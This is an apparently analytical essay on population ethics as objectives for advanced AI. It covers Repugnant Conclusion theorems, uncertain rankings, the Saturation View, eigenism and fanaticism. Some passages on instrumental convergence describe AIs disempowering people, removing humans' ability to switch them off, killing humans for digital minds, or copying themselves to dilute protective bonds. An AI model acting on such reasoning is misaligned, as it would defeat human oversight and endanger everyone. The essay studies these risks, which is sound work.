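Late in life, Parfit offered a reason for such a gap. As lives get worse, people lose the best things in them, such as art, science and deep friendship. That loss of quality conflicts with the gain in quantity, so the comparison may be imprecise. Arrhenius responds in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* with the example of a life of sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering. Such a life contains all the best things and could still be barely worth living. Parfit's reason for a gap doesn't apply to a population of these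 lives, so the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion still works for them. By Egalitarian Dominance, an equally large population of dull lives that are slightly better overall would be better still.

### Giving each ranking a probability

Eckersley's other proposal keeps complete rankings but gives each one a probability of being correct. The AI might be 70% sure that one outcome is better than another and 30% sure of the reverse.

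Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the probabilities that the correct ranking violates each condition. Then *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ ≥ 1. These probabilities can't all be below 1/4, so at least one condition has at least a 25% chance of being violated. The same reasoning gives 1/*n* for a circle with *n* steps. Eckersley derives this bound with a longer argument that uses inequalities for each pair of outcomes.

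The bound can't be improved, because an AI could give a probability of 25% to each of these rankings:

| Ranking, best first | A theory that ranks them this way | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A, H | Total view | Quality |
| H, C, B, A | Critical level of 5 | Dominance Addition |
| A, H, C, B | Only the best-off person counts | Inequality Aversion |
| B, A, H, C | None with serious defenders | Egalitarian Dominance |

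In practice the figure is higher than 25%, because hardly anyone would give much probability to the last ranking, which puts a trillion people at 2 above a trillion at 3. If that ranking is ruled out, one of the other three conditions has at least a one in three chance of being violated.

Longer circles allow more confidence in each step. *Impossible Ethics* (Moberger 2024) makes a similar point with a lottery that has a trillion tickets and one winner. "This ticket will lose" is almost certainly true of each ticket, though it can't be true of them all. Moberger uses the example to argue that a conflict between moral intuitions doesn't show that they are generally unreliable. A circle of only four steps allows less confidence in each step, because the doubt is divided among fewer of them.

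### What to do without a verdict

An AI with an incomplete or uncertain objective still has to do something. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, notes that philosophers have reached very little consensus on how to choose when it is indeterminate which option is better. Eckersley lists several possibilities and calls none of them ideal:

- The AI could do nothing. But inaction also has an outcome, and an AI that already runs the power supply would be choosing whoever now gets the power.
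- It could choose at random. A coin flip between H and Z has a 50% chance of killing every human.
- It could treat the options as equally good. This permits the series of switches described in the last section, which left all the humans a point worse off for nothing.
- It could look for an option that is clearly better. On the critical-range view, S is clearly better than H, so the search could end with everyone dead.
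- It could ask people. They have the same conflicting intuitions, but they can take responsibility for the choice and change their minds later.
- It could do research to break the tie.

For a choice between H and Z, asking and research are the most sensible options as long as the humans stay alive in the meantime, because an AI can move from H to Z later but can't bring back people it has killed. Waiting still favors some theories over others, since on the total view every year of delay loses an enormous number of lives. But it is easier to defend than an irreversible step that the AI's own objective doesn't support.

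Probabilities give the AI more information, but they can also produce a cycle. Suppose it assigns probability 1/3 each to the total view, the critical level of 5 and the view that only the best-off person counts. Then A is better than H with probability 2/3, B is better than A with probability 2/3, C is better than B with probability 1, and H is better than C with probability 2/3. An AI that always chose the option more likely to be better in each pair would cycle through them endlessly, as majority voting did with Ana, Ben and Cara.

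Eckersley suggests that the AI take the option most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With all four outcomes available, H, A and C each have a one-third chance of being best, so the AI asks. But if the margin is 20 percentage points and the AI is offered the outcomes two at a time, one option always leads by more than the margin, so the AI cycles through the outcomes without asking anyone. To prevent this, designers would have to apply the rule to whole plans rather than to successive pairs.

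### Certainty and taking power from others

Eckersley has a further reason for wanting uncertain objectives. AI safety researchers worry about instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps. One such step is to disempower anybody who might interfere. Eckersley thinks this tendency is closely connected with moral certainty, and puts forward two conjectures:

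- Powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives that always favour more of something will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases.
- Powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do so unless the others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives.

He doesn't prove either conjecture. He supports them mainly by analogy with human politics, where totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty. The conjecture about objectives held with certainty is plausible, since an AI that is sure what the best future looks like gains nothing from letting others steer towards a different one. Even an AI that cared only about the people now alive might keep them at 80 and still take away their ability to switch it off.

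The conjecture about uncertain objectives is much weaker. The critical-range view leaves many comparisons open, but it ranks S above H at every level in the range. An AI with that objective has a definite reason to kill all humans and use their resources for digital minds, even if nobody tries to stop it. One could answer that humans threaten many objectives just by using energy, but then the exception would cover almost every case the conjecture was meant to exclude. Uncertainty makes an AI cautious only where its candidate objectives conflict, and more resources would help it achieve nearly all of them.

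### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

The other responses give up one of the conditions outright. Moberger thinks it can be reasonable to reject one of several conflicting claims if it is less compelling than the others and has different grounds. The remaining claims then form an argument against it. Few people would reject Egalitarian Dominance, but philosophers disagree about the other three conditions.

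Michael Huemer gives up Quality. In his 2008 paper *In Defence of Repugnance*, he uses an argument like the one from H to C as a reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Zuber and colleagues made a weaker claim in a 2021 joint statement. As Sakamoto summarises it, they argued that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion shouldn't be the main goal of the search for a good theory. That leaves designers free to consider the total view, but it doesn't imply that Z is better than H.

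A designer who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion still faces problems. Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) replaces the requirement to avoid it with a weaker one and still reaches an impossibility. Another of his theorems leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which adds people in agony to the larger population. On the total view, for example, 100 billion minds at −100 together with 11 trillion at 1 are better than H, because they total 10¹² points and H totals 8 × 10¹¹. Someone who accepts Z may well reject this.

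Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the disputed conclusions into an AI while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement. The same objection applies to his own proposal, though less strongly. An AI that has no verdict on H and C also departs from what most people believe about excellent lives.

### Small steps and vague borders

Thomas criticizes Inequality Aversion, which step 2 mainly relies on. In that step, the welfare of 10 billion people falls from 81 to 2 so that a much larger group can gain one point each. He doubts that benefits almost too small to notice could make up for the loss of all real joy in the world.

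Arrhenius answers by dividing the loss into small steps. One person might drop from 81 to 80 while a thousand others rise from 1 to 80. Almost everyone would approve of that trade, and enough such trades bring everybody to 2. One can resist this argument by denying that small steps ever lead from an excellent life to a drab one. Thomas illustrates this with a theory that ranks populations by their total love and uses money only to break ties. If excellent lives contain love and drab lives don't, no number of drab lives can outweigh a single excellent one.

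But Thomas himself gives a good reason to believe in small steps. Suppose a century of intense pleasure is replaced with neutral experience one millisecond at a time, until only a minute of pleasure is left. That takes about three trillion steps, and none of them seems to matter much.

He then suggests that "excellent life" may be vague in the way "tall" seems to be. Taking a millimetre off a tall tree never seems to stop it being tall, but taking off enough millimetres does. If "tall" has no exact border, nobody can identify the millimetre that made the difference. Suppose a theory ranks populations first by the number of excellent lives minus the number of terrible ones, and then by total welfare. It ranks H above C because nobody in C has an excellent life. Somewhere between 80 and 3 there must be a one-point drop in welfare that no number of extra lives can make up for, but no particular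 drop is definitely the one.

This explains why each step looks harmless, but software has to compare particular numbers. The designers could spread their uncertainty evenly over the 77 one-point drops from 80 to 3, which would make the AI about 98.7% confident in each step.

Thomas is pessimistic about theories of this type because of how they handle risk. In one choice, the first option is a sure outcome containing ten times as many drab lives as Z. The second is a gamble that almost certainly gives Z but has a one in a trillion chance of giving H. The sure outcome seems better. If so, the advantage of H over Z is at most some finite multiple of the value of the extra drab lives. As long as each drab life keeps its value, enough of them will outweigh H.

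### Refusing to offset suffering

Knutsson thinks the theorems pose no problem for his view, on which happiness can never make up for someone else's suffering. Four of the six theorems he counts by Arrhenius assume that it sometimes can. The third item on the six-condition list is the mildest form of this assumption. Anyone who rejects even that form must hold that lifting a trillion people from barely good lives to splendid ones isn't worth having one person at −1. Knutsson accepts this, but many people who would refuse to create the victims in S would find it extreme.

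The four-condition theorem is harder for Knutsson to avoid. Nobody in H, A, B or C has welfare below zero, so refusing to offset suffering doesn't help. He avoids the theorem only by denying that positive welfare exists, which makes the four populations as described impossible. He adds that when philosophers describe barely good lives in detail, they usually include illness, boredom or other ills, which could explain why adding such lives seems bad. That is a good reason to be careful with the examples, but anyone who thinks some lives are good still has to reject one of the four conditions.

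### Rules that avoid both conclusions

Sakamoto shows that some rules avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion while treating everyone impartially, favouring transfers from rich to poor and counting any gain that harms nobody as an improvement. Each has a high price:

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Total welfare, rescaled so that it levels off at a ceiling, plus the geometric mean | One neutral life can ruin a utopia |
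| Least suffering first, then a variable-value score for the happy | One mind slightly below zero outweighs any amount of happiness |
| Leximin, after filling up the smaller population with imaginary people as well off as its best-off member | One mind at 95 beats ten trillion at 94 |

The geometric mean in the first rule is the *n*th root of the product of everyone's welfare, and it counts as zero if anyone is at zero or below. Suppose the ceiling is 1. A trillion minds at 90 score about 91. Adding one neutral mind cuts the score to about 1, so the civilisation ranks below one person at 2. Sakamoto presents these rules to show that both conclusions can be avoided, and doesn't recommend any of them.

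He thinks the serious candidates fall into two groups. Critical-level views keep independence, which means that people unaffected by a choice never change the ranking of the options, but they imply the close relative of the Repugnant Conclusion described in the last section. Other theories avoid it by giving up independence.

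## Giving less weight to copies and near-duplicates

The theories so far rank outcomes by how many beings there are and how well each of them lives, regardless of how much the beings differ. Nobody has needed to consider those differences, because no two humans have lived exactly the same life. But a company could run one digital mind on a million computers with identical inputs, and all million copies would think and feel the same things at the same moments.

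### Whether a copy has an experience of its own

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. Duplication is the view that there are two experiences, and Unification is the view that there is only one, with two physical bases.

The choice could reverse the ranking of the four outcomes. Suppose that within each of M and Z, all the digital minds are copies of one mind, and that S contains copies of one happy mind and one victim. On Unification, M's digital minds add only 20 points to the humans' 7 × 10¹¹, Z totals 1, and S totals −10. An AI that maximised total welfare would bring about H on Unification and Z on Duplication.

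Bostrom defends Duplication with the case of someone who is about to copy a brain in severe pain. On Unification, making the copy adds no pain, so the pain is no reason not to make it. The implications are worse if the universe is infinite, as it may well be, because random processes would then almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, and nothing anyone did could add to the pain or pleasure in the world. Unification also implies that a brain might start having experiences at 10:32 pm because it entered a state that had never occurred before, and stop at 10:34 because its next state had already occurred in another galaxy. The only defender of Unification whom Bostrom found, Zuboff, used it to argue that all conscious life is a single person.

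These are strong reasons to count copies separately, but counting them is still difficult. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind. Someone slices every part of it lengthwise, slides insulation between the halves and pulls them apart, which leaves two computers running the same mind. He argues that one mind becomes two when the insulation goes in, because only then could the halves respond differently to different inputs. If the insulation sometimes lets signals through, there can even be a fractional number of experiences. An AI that maximised total welfare might therefore double that total by inserting insulation.

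### Why most theories favour a world of copies

Even if every copy has its own experience, the thousandth may add less value to the world than the first. The philosopher William MacAskill has developed a theory of this kind with Christian Tarsney and published a draft in April 2026. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) begins with two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people live very good lives that are all different. Homogeneity has just as many people, but all are exact copies of the best-off person in Variety.

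Two principles together imply that Homogeneity is better:

- Pareto, familiar from Harsanyi's theorem: a change that is better for some beings and worse for none makes the world better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of beings at each welfare level, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains only a sailor at 88, a composer at 89 and a gardener at 90. By Pareto, raising the sailor and the composer to 90 makes the world better. A world with three copies of the gardener also has three people at 90, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as the improved world. The world with three gardeners is therefore better than Variety.

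The total, average and critical-level views accept both principles, and so do prioritarianism and leximin when the population size is fixed. An AI that followed the total view would therefore copy its most efficient design until it ran out of energy.

Forethought argues that filling the universe with repetitions of the single best moment would be a loss even if variety had no useful effects. A moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything anyone has felt so far would never happen, only because another moment scored very slightly higher. Most people with a very long life ahead of them would also choose many kinds of wonderful experience over endless repetition of the best one, even if they could never get bored. And the first carving of Michelangelo's *David* seems to have had more value than any replica.

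Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's better. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, answers that the same objection would rule out any value in art or nature beyond what they do for people. He also compares the lives in a population to the moments in a life. Someone who chooses a varied life makes some of her moments worse than they could have been, and it would be odd to object on behalf of those moments.

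The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a person with a varied life can enjoy it as a whole, but nobody lives through all the lives in Variety. MacAskill can reply that the boundaries between people don't matter morally, but many people who like variety would not accept that. For them, the case for Variety rests on the direct judgment that it is better, which some readers of the draft did not share.

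A reader of MacAskill's replies suggested that the problem may lie in the account of welfare. If friendship is part of a good life and requires people to differ from each other, a world of clones can't have such high welfare. An AI would then have to copy whole communities. The reader found endless copies of an improved Earth much less troubling than endless copies of one person.

### How the Saturation View scores a world

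The Saturation View replaces the sum of welfare with a score for how widely good experiences cover the range of possible ones. It works in four steps:

1. Sort experiences into types and place the types on a map, with similar types close together. The feeling of discovering a proof might be near that of solving a crossword and far from that of swimming.
2. Let each experience add intensity to its own place on the map and to places nearby, in proportion to its welfare. Good and bad experiences have separate intensities.
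3. Convert intensity into brightness with a function φ that is concave, meaning that each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and bounded, meaning that brightness never passes a ceiling.
4. Add up the brightness from good experiences and subtract the brightness from bad ones.

If the map is divided into cells, each with good intensity *I*⁺ and bad intensity *I*⁻, the score is the sum of φ(*I*⁺) − φ(*I*⁻) over all cells. In the full theory, the map is continuous and some regions can have higher ceilings than others.

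A life's type does not depend on its welfare, so a happier sailor's life is still the same type of life. This partly answers a reader's worry that, in a world of equally contented people, the view would give all new resources to one tycoon. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but only if the tycoon's life differs in type, not just in welfare.

#### A map with nine cells

Forethought illustrates the view with a grid of three rows and three columns. The eight outer cells are types of experience with positive or negative welfare of at least 0.01 in size. Each experience in an outer cell spreads its intensity equally across that cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. The central cell holds every experience with welfare closer to zero than that, and these affect only the central cell. The function φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1) converts intensity to brightness, so an intensity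 of 1 gives a brightness of 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

If a world has 48 points of welfare, all from copies of one type in the middle of an edge, that cell and its five neighbours get 8 points each. Each of the six cells then has a brightness of 8/9, and the world scores 5.33. Adding copies brings each cell's brightness closer to 1, but the total never reaches 6. A type in a corner has only three neighbours, so a world containing only its copies always scores below 4.

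If we now divide the same 48 points equally among the four corner types, each corner cell has an intensity of 3. Each edge cell has 6, with 3 from each of two corner types, and the centre has 12, with 3 from each of the four. The score is 4 × 3/4 + 4 × 6/7 + 12/13, or about 7.35.

| Total welfare | One type, on an edge | Four types, in the corners |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 5.33 | 7.35 |
| 480 | 5.93 | 8.80 |
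| 4,800 | 5.99 | 8.98 |

The varied world approaches 9, and its first 48 points are already worth more than any amount of welfare from one type.

The toy model exaggerates how soon copies lose their value. MacAskill thinks that a second blissful clone adds almost as much value as the first. He therefore prefers a function that stays nearly linear until there are enormous numbers of near-copies, and a map on which each type reaches only a tiny area. A trivial change, such as a different shade on a background object, barely affects where an experience falls on the map. On Unification, the same change would turn a copy that adds no value into a new experience with full value.

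### The step that blocks the Repugnant Conclusion

In the last section, an argument led from H to a huge population of barely good lives by first adding people and then making everyone equal. The Saturation View allows the first step in the toy model but blocks the second.

The world with four corner types and 480 points scores 8.80. Adding any number of barely positive experiences brightens only the central cell, whose brightness is already 0.99, so the world gets very slightly better. Equality then requires bringing everyone to the same barely positive level, where nobody in this model can have any of the outer types of experience. The whole population ends up in the central cell, and the score falls below 1. The view supports equality when people keep the types of experience they had, which is impossible here.

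The view depends on an assumption called low-welfare confinement, which is that no number or arrangement of barely positive experiences can produce as much value as the best worlds made of better experiences. One of Forethought's two defences of this assumption is that the map only has to capture variety worth having, and our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion is evidence about which variety that is. This defence makes the view consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that the conclusion is repugnant.

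The other defence is that some types of experience, such as creative insight and awe at something sublime, seem always to have more than a trace of value, whereas riding a bicycle can be barely pleasant. If many types exist only at high welfare and few exist only near zero, barely positive experiences will span a much smaller range of types than very good ones.

That is plausible for single experiences but not for whole lives. A life can contain all the best things and still be barely worth living, as in Arrhenius's example of splendid years followed by horrible suffering. Parfit called these "rollercoaster" lives, and a population of them could cover the whole map. MacAskill leans towards scoring experiences, which means accepting a version of the Repugnant Conclusion with rollercoaster lives. He says this version doesn't seem repugnant to him, and he is commissioning research on what other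 people think.

#### Where copies start to lose value

Confinement also guarantees less than a designer might expect. It implies that some excellent world beats every barely positive one, but that world may need far more people than H has. The figures for H, M, Z and S don't specify how alike the minds are, so the Saturation View can't rank them without further assumptions. Suppose that:

- the humans in H and M are divided equally among the four corner types
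- the digital minds in M are all of one edge type
- the happy minds in S are all of one edge type, and the victims all of one corner type
- a welfare of 1 counts as barely positive, so Z lies entirely in the central cell.

With φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + *k*), a cell reaches half its maximum brightness at intensity *k*. The table shows the scores for three values of *k*.

| *k* | H | M | Z | S | Ranking, best first |
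|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 8.88 | 8.94 | 1.00 | 2.02 | M, H, S, Z |
| 10¹² | 0.72 | 4.81 | 1.00 | 5.16 | S, M, Z, H |
| 10¹⁸ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.99 × 10⁻⁴ | Z, S, M, H |

With the lowest *k*, M ranks first, which it did not do under any theory in the earlier comparison. With the highest *k*, the ranking is the same as on the total view. Forethought gives an example in which reaching half brightness takes more than trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. An AI with a setting like that would treat all four outcomes almost exactly as the total view does. It would still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in principle, because some world would be too good for barely positive lives to match, but it would choose Z over H.

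### Worlds already full of suffering

If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, extra suffering counts for little once there is enough of it. Suppose a world contains 3,996 points of suffering from copies of one corner type, which gives each of four cells a bad intensity of 999 and a brightness of 0.999. Doubling all that suffering raises each cell's brightness to 0.9995, which lowers the world's value by only 0.002 across the four cells. A single mildly pleasant moment with a welfare of 0.009, in a central cell with no good experiences yet, adds 0.009, so the AI would double the suffering to produce that moment.

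Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. It points out that any theory that limits how bad things can get and maximises expected value has a similar problem. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or already full of suffering. You can take an action that would create one barely good life if the universe is empty, but a trillion suffering lives if it is full. Under such a theory, you should do this if the full universe is already close enough to the limit.

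Removing the floor but keeping the ceiling creates a different problem, because badness would add up without limit and enough barely negative lives would outweigh the best possible future. A designer could instead place the floor much further from zero than the ceiling. More suffering could then accumulate before further suffering stopped counting for much, but some amount of varied suffering would outweigh any amount of happiness. Forethought considers this implication but doesn't decide whether it would be a flaw.

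Scoring experiences rather than lives creates another problem. A population might consist of lives that each contain 12 points of pleasure, of kinds that vary across the population, and 13 points of pain from identical headaches. Every life is bad overall, so an enormous number of them should make the world worse. But in the toy model, the pleasures light nearly all nine cells while the headaches, in a corner, darken at most four, so the world scores about 5. In the full theory, where the areas are tiny, the headaches would barely lower the score. A single limit on all bad experiences wouldn't help unless it was about as large as the limit on good ones.

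Some readers doubted that varied torture is worse than the same torture repeated. MacAskill weakly feels that it is, but notes that a designer could treat all bad experiences as one type that covers the whole map. Identical pain would then lose its advantage in the headache case. But the single type would saturate too, so additional suffering would still count for too little.

Bostrom's infinite universe is also a problem. If every kind of experience already occurs infinitely often, each already counts for as much as it can, and nothing anyone does can change the score. Forethought considers accepting this, but leans towards using hyperreals, a number system that includes infinitesimals. One more happy life then raises the score by an infinitely small amount, which is enough for an AI to tell better outcomes from worse ones, though it is a strange measure of what a life is worth.

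In a finite universe, the view also violates independence, since the value of a new life depends on who else exists. This is less of a problem than on the average view, because ancient Egyptians or distant aliens affect the value of a new mind only if their experiences were similar to its own. But an AI could not know whether they were. The view also gives less weight to a tortured person's suffering if a trillion others have suffered in the same way, even though that person suffers just as much.

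### Weighting welfare by connection to the agent

Eigenism also discounts copies, but on grounds of identity. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in June 2026 to work out what an AI has reason to care about when engineers can copy, pause or merge it. He argues that an agent is a pattern of memories, values, relationships and projects, and that other beings can carry parts of this pattern.

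An agent *u* scores an outcome by adding up *c*ᵤ(*i*) × *w*ᵢ for every being *i*. Here *w*ᵢ is the being's welfare, and *c*ᵤ(*i*) is its connectedness, the share of the agent's pattern that it carries. In Hendrycks's main version, beings who carry the same piece of information split the credit for it equally, so a memory that only two people share counts half for each, and a language with a billion speakers counts a billionth for each. The method is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among people who produce something together.

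The shares of all existing beings add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of their welfare. If an AI has a thousand identical copies and deletes 999, the remaining copy still has everything the thousand had. Hendrycks compares the deletion to closing browser tabs. A community can also be an agent, with a pattern made of its laws, history and mutual trust. He thinks public decisions should start from that pattern.

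#### Why barely happy strangers add so little

Hendrycks uses the split to block the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose a community has *N* members with high welfare *w*ₕ, and a share *g* of its pattern is generic (basic biology and common knowledge, for example). Someone proposes adding *M* strangers who have barely positive welfare *w*ₗ and carry only the generic part.

1. Before the strangers arrive, each member's share of the generic part is *g*/*N*.
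2. Afterwards, *N* + *M* beings carry it, so each has a share of *g*/(*N* + *M*).
3. The strangers together contribute *g* × *w*ₗ × *M*/(*N* + *M*). Since *M*/(*N* + *M*) is always below 1, this is less than *g* × *w*ₗ however many strangers there are.
4. The members lose exactly the connectedness that the strangers gain. The score therefore changes by *g* × (*w*ₗ − *w*ₕ) × *M*/(*N* + *M*), which is negative because *w*ₗ is lower than *w*ₕ.

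If the 10 billion humans in H are at 80 and *g* is 10%, any number of strangers at 1 contribute less than 0.1 points, and the community's score falls from 80 towards 72.1.

If the digital minds in the other outcomes also carry only the generic tenth of the pattern, then from present-day humanity's standpoint H would score 80, M about 65, S about 9 and Z 0.1. The humans' deaths in S and Z destroy the other nine tenths. Eigenism therefore gives an AI that takes humanity's standpoint a direct reason to keep existing people alive, which the total view and the Saturation View do not.

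An AI that starts from its own pattern could rank the outcomes very differently. If minds like the happy ones in S carry 90% of its pattern and humans carry 10%, it would score S at about 81 and H at 8. The AI and the humans could agree on every fact, apply the theory correctly and still want opposite futures. Eigenism therefore gives each agent its own ranking of outcomes, although an axiology is supposed to provide a single ranking.

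### Objections to eigenism

*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects to how Hendrycks' theory treats copies. Under that theory, if Bob is being tortured, adding a million identical copies of him in the same state doesn't make the outcome worse, because they all share his weight. Creating 10 billion such copies would be less bad than creating one unique person in mild discomfort. In an infinite universe with endless copies of everyone, no particular person on Earth would have any weight.

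The essay also finds that eigenism shares the faults of the average view. Step 4 confirms this, because the score rises whenever the newcomers are better off than the members, even if everyone is miserable.

Strangers get very little weight in Hendrycks's illustrative estimates, which give a person a connectedness of 0.577 to herself, 0.093 to her spouse and 6 × 10⁻¹³ to a stranger abroad. Her own welfare therefore counts about 900 billion times as much as the stranger's. Her connectedness to all 7.8 billion foreign strangers adds up to about 0.005, so she should give up at most 0.0085 points of her own welfare to give each of them one point.

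The essay's deepest objection is that similarity is the wrong thing to care about. If similarity mattered, an alien species with brains more like ours would count for more than another species with the same capacities for joy and pain. A parent who could save only one child would have to save a stranger's child over their own if the stranger's child carried more of the parent's pattern. Parents do favour their own children, but few would accept resemblance as the reason.

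Parts of Hendrycks's proposal could be used to defend it. He describes the estimates as rough, and argues that agents have further reasons not to harm strangers. Cruelty damages the cooperation that everyone depends on, and an AI that discards a weak partner gives other AIs reason not to trust it. These reasons would protect strangers from an AI that still needs others, but would protect them much less from one that could take control alone.

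He also notes that the penalty for redundancy comes from the Shapley version of eigenism and is not essential to the view. A designer could drop it, and a million tortured copies of Bob would then count a million times. But the penalty also limits the value of barely happy strangers. Without it, their generic overlap would add up with their numbers, and a large enough population could again outweigh the community.

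### The two theories as objectives for an AI

| | Saturation View | Eigenism |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must measure | Welfare, and how similar each experience is to every other | Welfare, and how much of one agent's pattern each being carries |
| Who sets the measure | Whoever draws the map and chooses the curve | Whoever chooses the agent and decides what belongs to its pattern |
| Extra copies of a happy mind | Nearly full value until their region fills up | A share of the weight one mind would have |
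| Why keep existing humans | They contribute variety | They carry the agent's pattern |
| A cheap way to raise the score | Trivial differences that the map treats as large | Happy newcomers who take weight from the unhappy |

Neither measure exists yet. Hendrycks tried three ways of estimating connectedness, including one based on how much time people spend together, but the inputs are informed guesses. Forethought acknowledges that its map has a similar limitation, and suggests treating the types and distances as mathematical structures that produce the desired results.

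Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to that method. Its main argument, which draws on John Stuart Mill, is that people find out which lives are worth living by trying them, so no theorist can draw the map in advance. It adds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This second point matters more for an AI than for a philosopher, because a philosopher who dislikes a result can redraw the map, while a powerful AI would already be looking for whatever its designers got wrong.

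An AI following the Saturation View would look for pairs of minds that are far apart on the map and take few resources to make. If its designers had measured distance by brain structure, the AI might produce many variations in wiring that make no difference to anyone's experience. MacAskill writes that, under this view, even a joyful and diverse future could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were of human origin. The AI would therefore also create many alien kinds of mind, whose welfare is the hardest to measure.

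Existing people would have little protection once their part of the map was bright. With *k* at 10⁹, killing half the humans in H, equally across the four types, lowers the score by about 1.3%, from 8.88 to 8.76, so a modest gain elsewhere on the map could outweigh five billion deaths.

Eigenism gives more protection to people the AI is connected to, and Hendrycks hopes to use this for safety. He proposes "identity engineering", in which an AI builds up a long private history with a particular person and comes to protect that person as part of itself. Such an AI might help that person in ways that harm billions of strangers. It could also weaken the bond by copying itself. When only the AI and the person have their shared memories, each gets half the weight given to those memories. If the AI makes 99 copies of itself, 101 beings have the memories, and the person's share falls from a half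 to less than a hundredth.

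## When enormous stakes meet small probabilities or small credences

Suppose an AI can keep H, with its 10 billion people at welfare 80, or start a project that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing Z and a 999 in 1,000 chance of leaving the world empty. An AI that maximises expected total welfare starts the project, because Z's 10¹⁵ points multiplied by 1/1,000 is 10¹², which is more than H's 8 × 10¹¹.

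Now suppose the AI can bring about Z for certain, but its designers doubt the total view. They think it has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, which is their credence in it. The rest of their credence goes to the view that counts only existing people, on which H still scores 8 × 10¹¹ and Z scores zero. If the AI multiplies each theory's score by the designers' credence in that theory and adds the results, H gets 8 × 10¹¹ and Z gets 10¹². These are the same numbers as before, so the AI again gives up H.

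Both problems arise because the total view puts no upper limit on value. A large enough population therefore makes up for any chance of success or credence in the theory, however small.

### A chain of good trades

Fanaticism means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to the certainty of a very large one. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it more exactly as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that getting *V* with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain. In an example from the online article *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a fanatic would trade a certain Utopia, however good, for a tiny chance of a sufficiently better Mega Utopia.

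Most people find it absurd to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show how hard this conclusion is to avoid in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Suppose you are dying, and you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is good for a number of years with 50,001 digits, but the chance that it works is below one in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night.

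You can respond in three ways. You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). You can refuse one of the trades, which they call timidity because it means that no gain, however large, would persuade you to accept a tiny additional risk. Or you can deny that "better than" is transitive.

An AI that planned to fill the universe would face similar trades. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) cites Bostrom's estimate that a superintelligence could create 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives with the universe's available energy. That is 48 tenfold increases from 10 billion lives. If each increase depended on a coin flip, with no lives left after a loss, each flip would multiply the expected total by five. An AI that maximised expected total welfare would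 therefore take every flip, though its chance of winning all 48 would be about one in 280 trillion.

A common defence of maximising expected value is that it produces good results over many bets. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and not long enough to win at long odds. Wilkinson answers that morality is about how the whole world goes, and the world contains countless people whose separate bets can average out. That answer is reasonable for donors choosing between charities, but it doesn't work for an AI that stakes the whole future on each bet, because a loss would leave nobody to make the other bets.

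### What it costs to refuse

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how valuable an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas object with the example of a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Changing it so that 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save 999 would surely make it better. In the next version, 99% of wins save 100,000 and the rest save 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and otherwise saves nobody. On a theory with a low enough limit, this last raffle is no better than the original, so at least one of the changes must not be an improvement, even though each saves ten times as many lives in 99% of wins and at worst one fewer.

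A ceiling also makes an action's value depend on people whom it can't affect, as variable-value views do. If distant galaxies held enough wonderful lives, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on badness even less plausible than one on goodness, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many.

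One could instead ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But the result then depends on how finely outcomes are described. "Ten years of happy life" may have a probability of one half, but each exact way those years could go has a tiny probability, so the rule could exclude them all. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only extreme outcomes, those so good or so bad that the chance of anything at least as extreme is below the threshold. This version would still be dangerous in an AI that judged each decision separately. If the AI ignored all risks below one in a million, it could take 10 million independent one-in-two-million risks of disaster, which would give a 99% chance of at least one disaster.

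Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept one of two results he finds absurd. Either multiplying all the values in a choice by the same number can change which option is better, or, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, no prize at the lower probability is better than even the smallest prize at the higher one. But the first result isn't so strange when the stakes are whole populations. Someone might give up the certainty of saving one life for a 90% chance of saving two, and still refuse to risk all of humanity for a 90% chance of doubling it.

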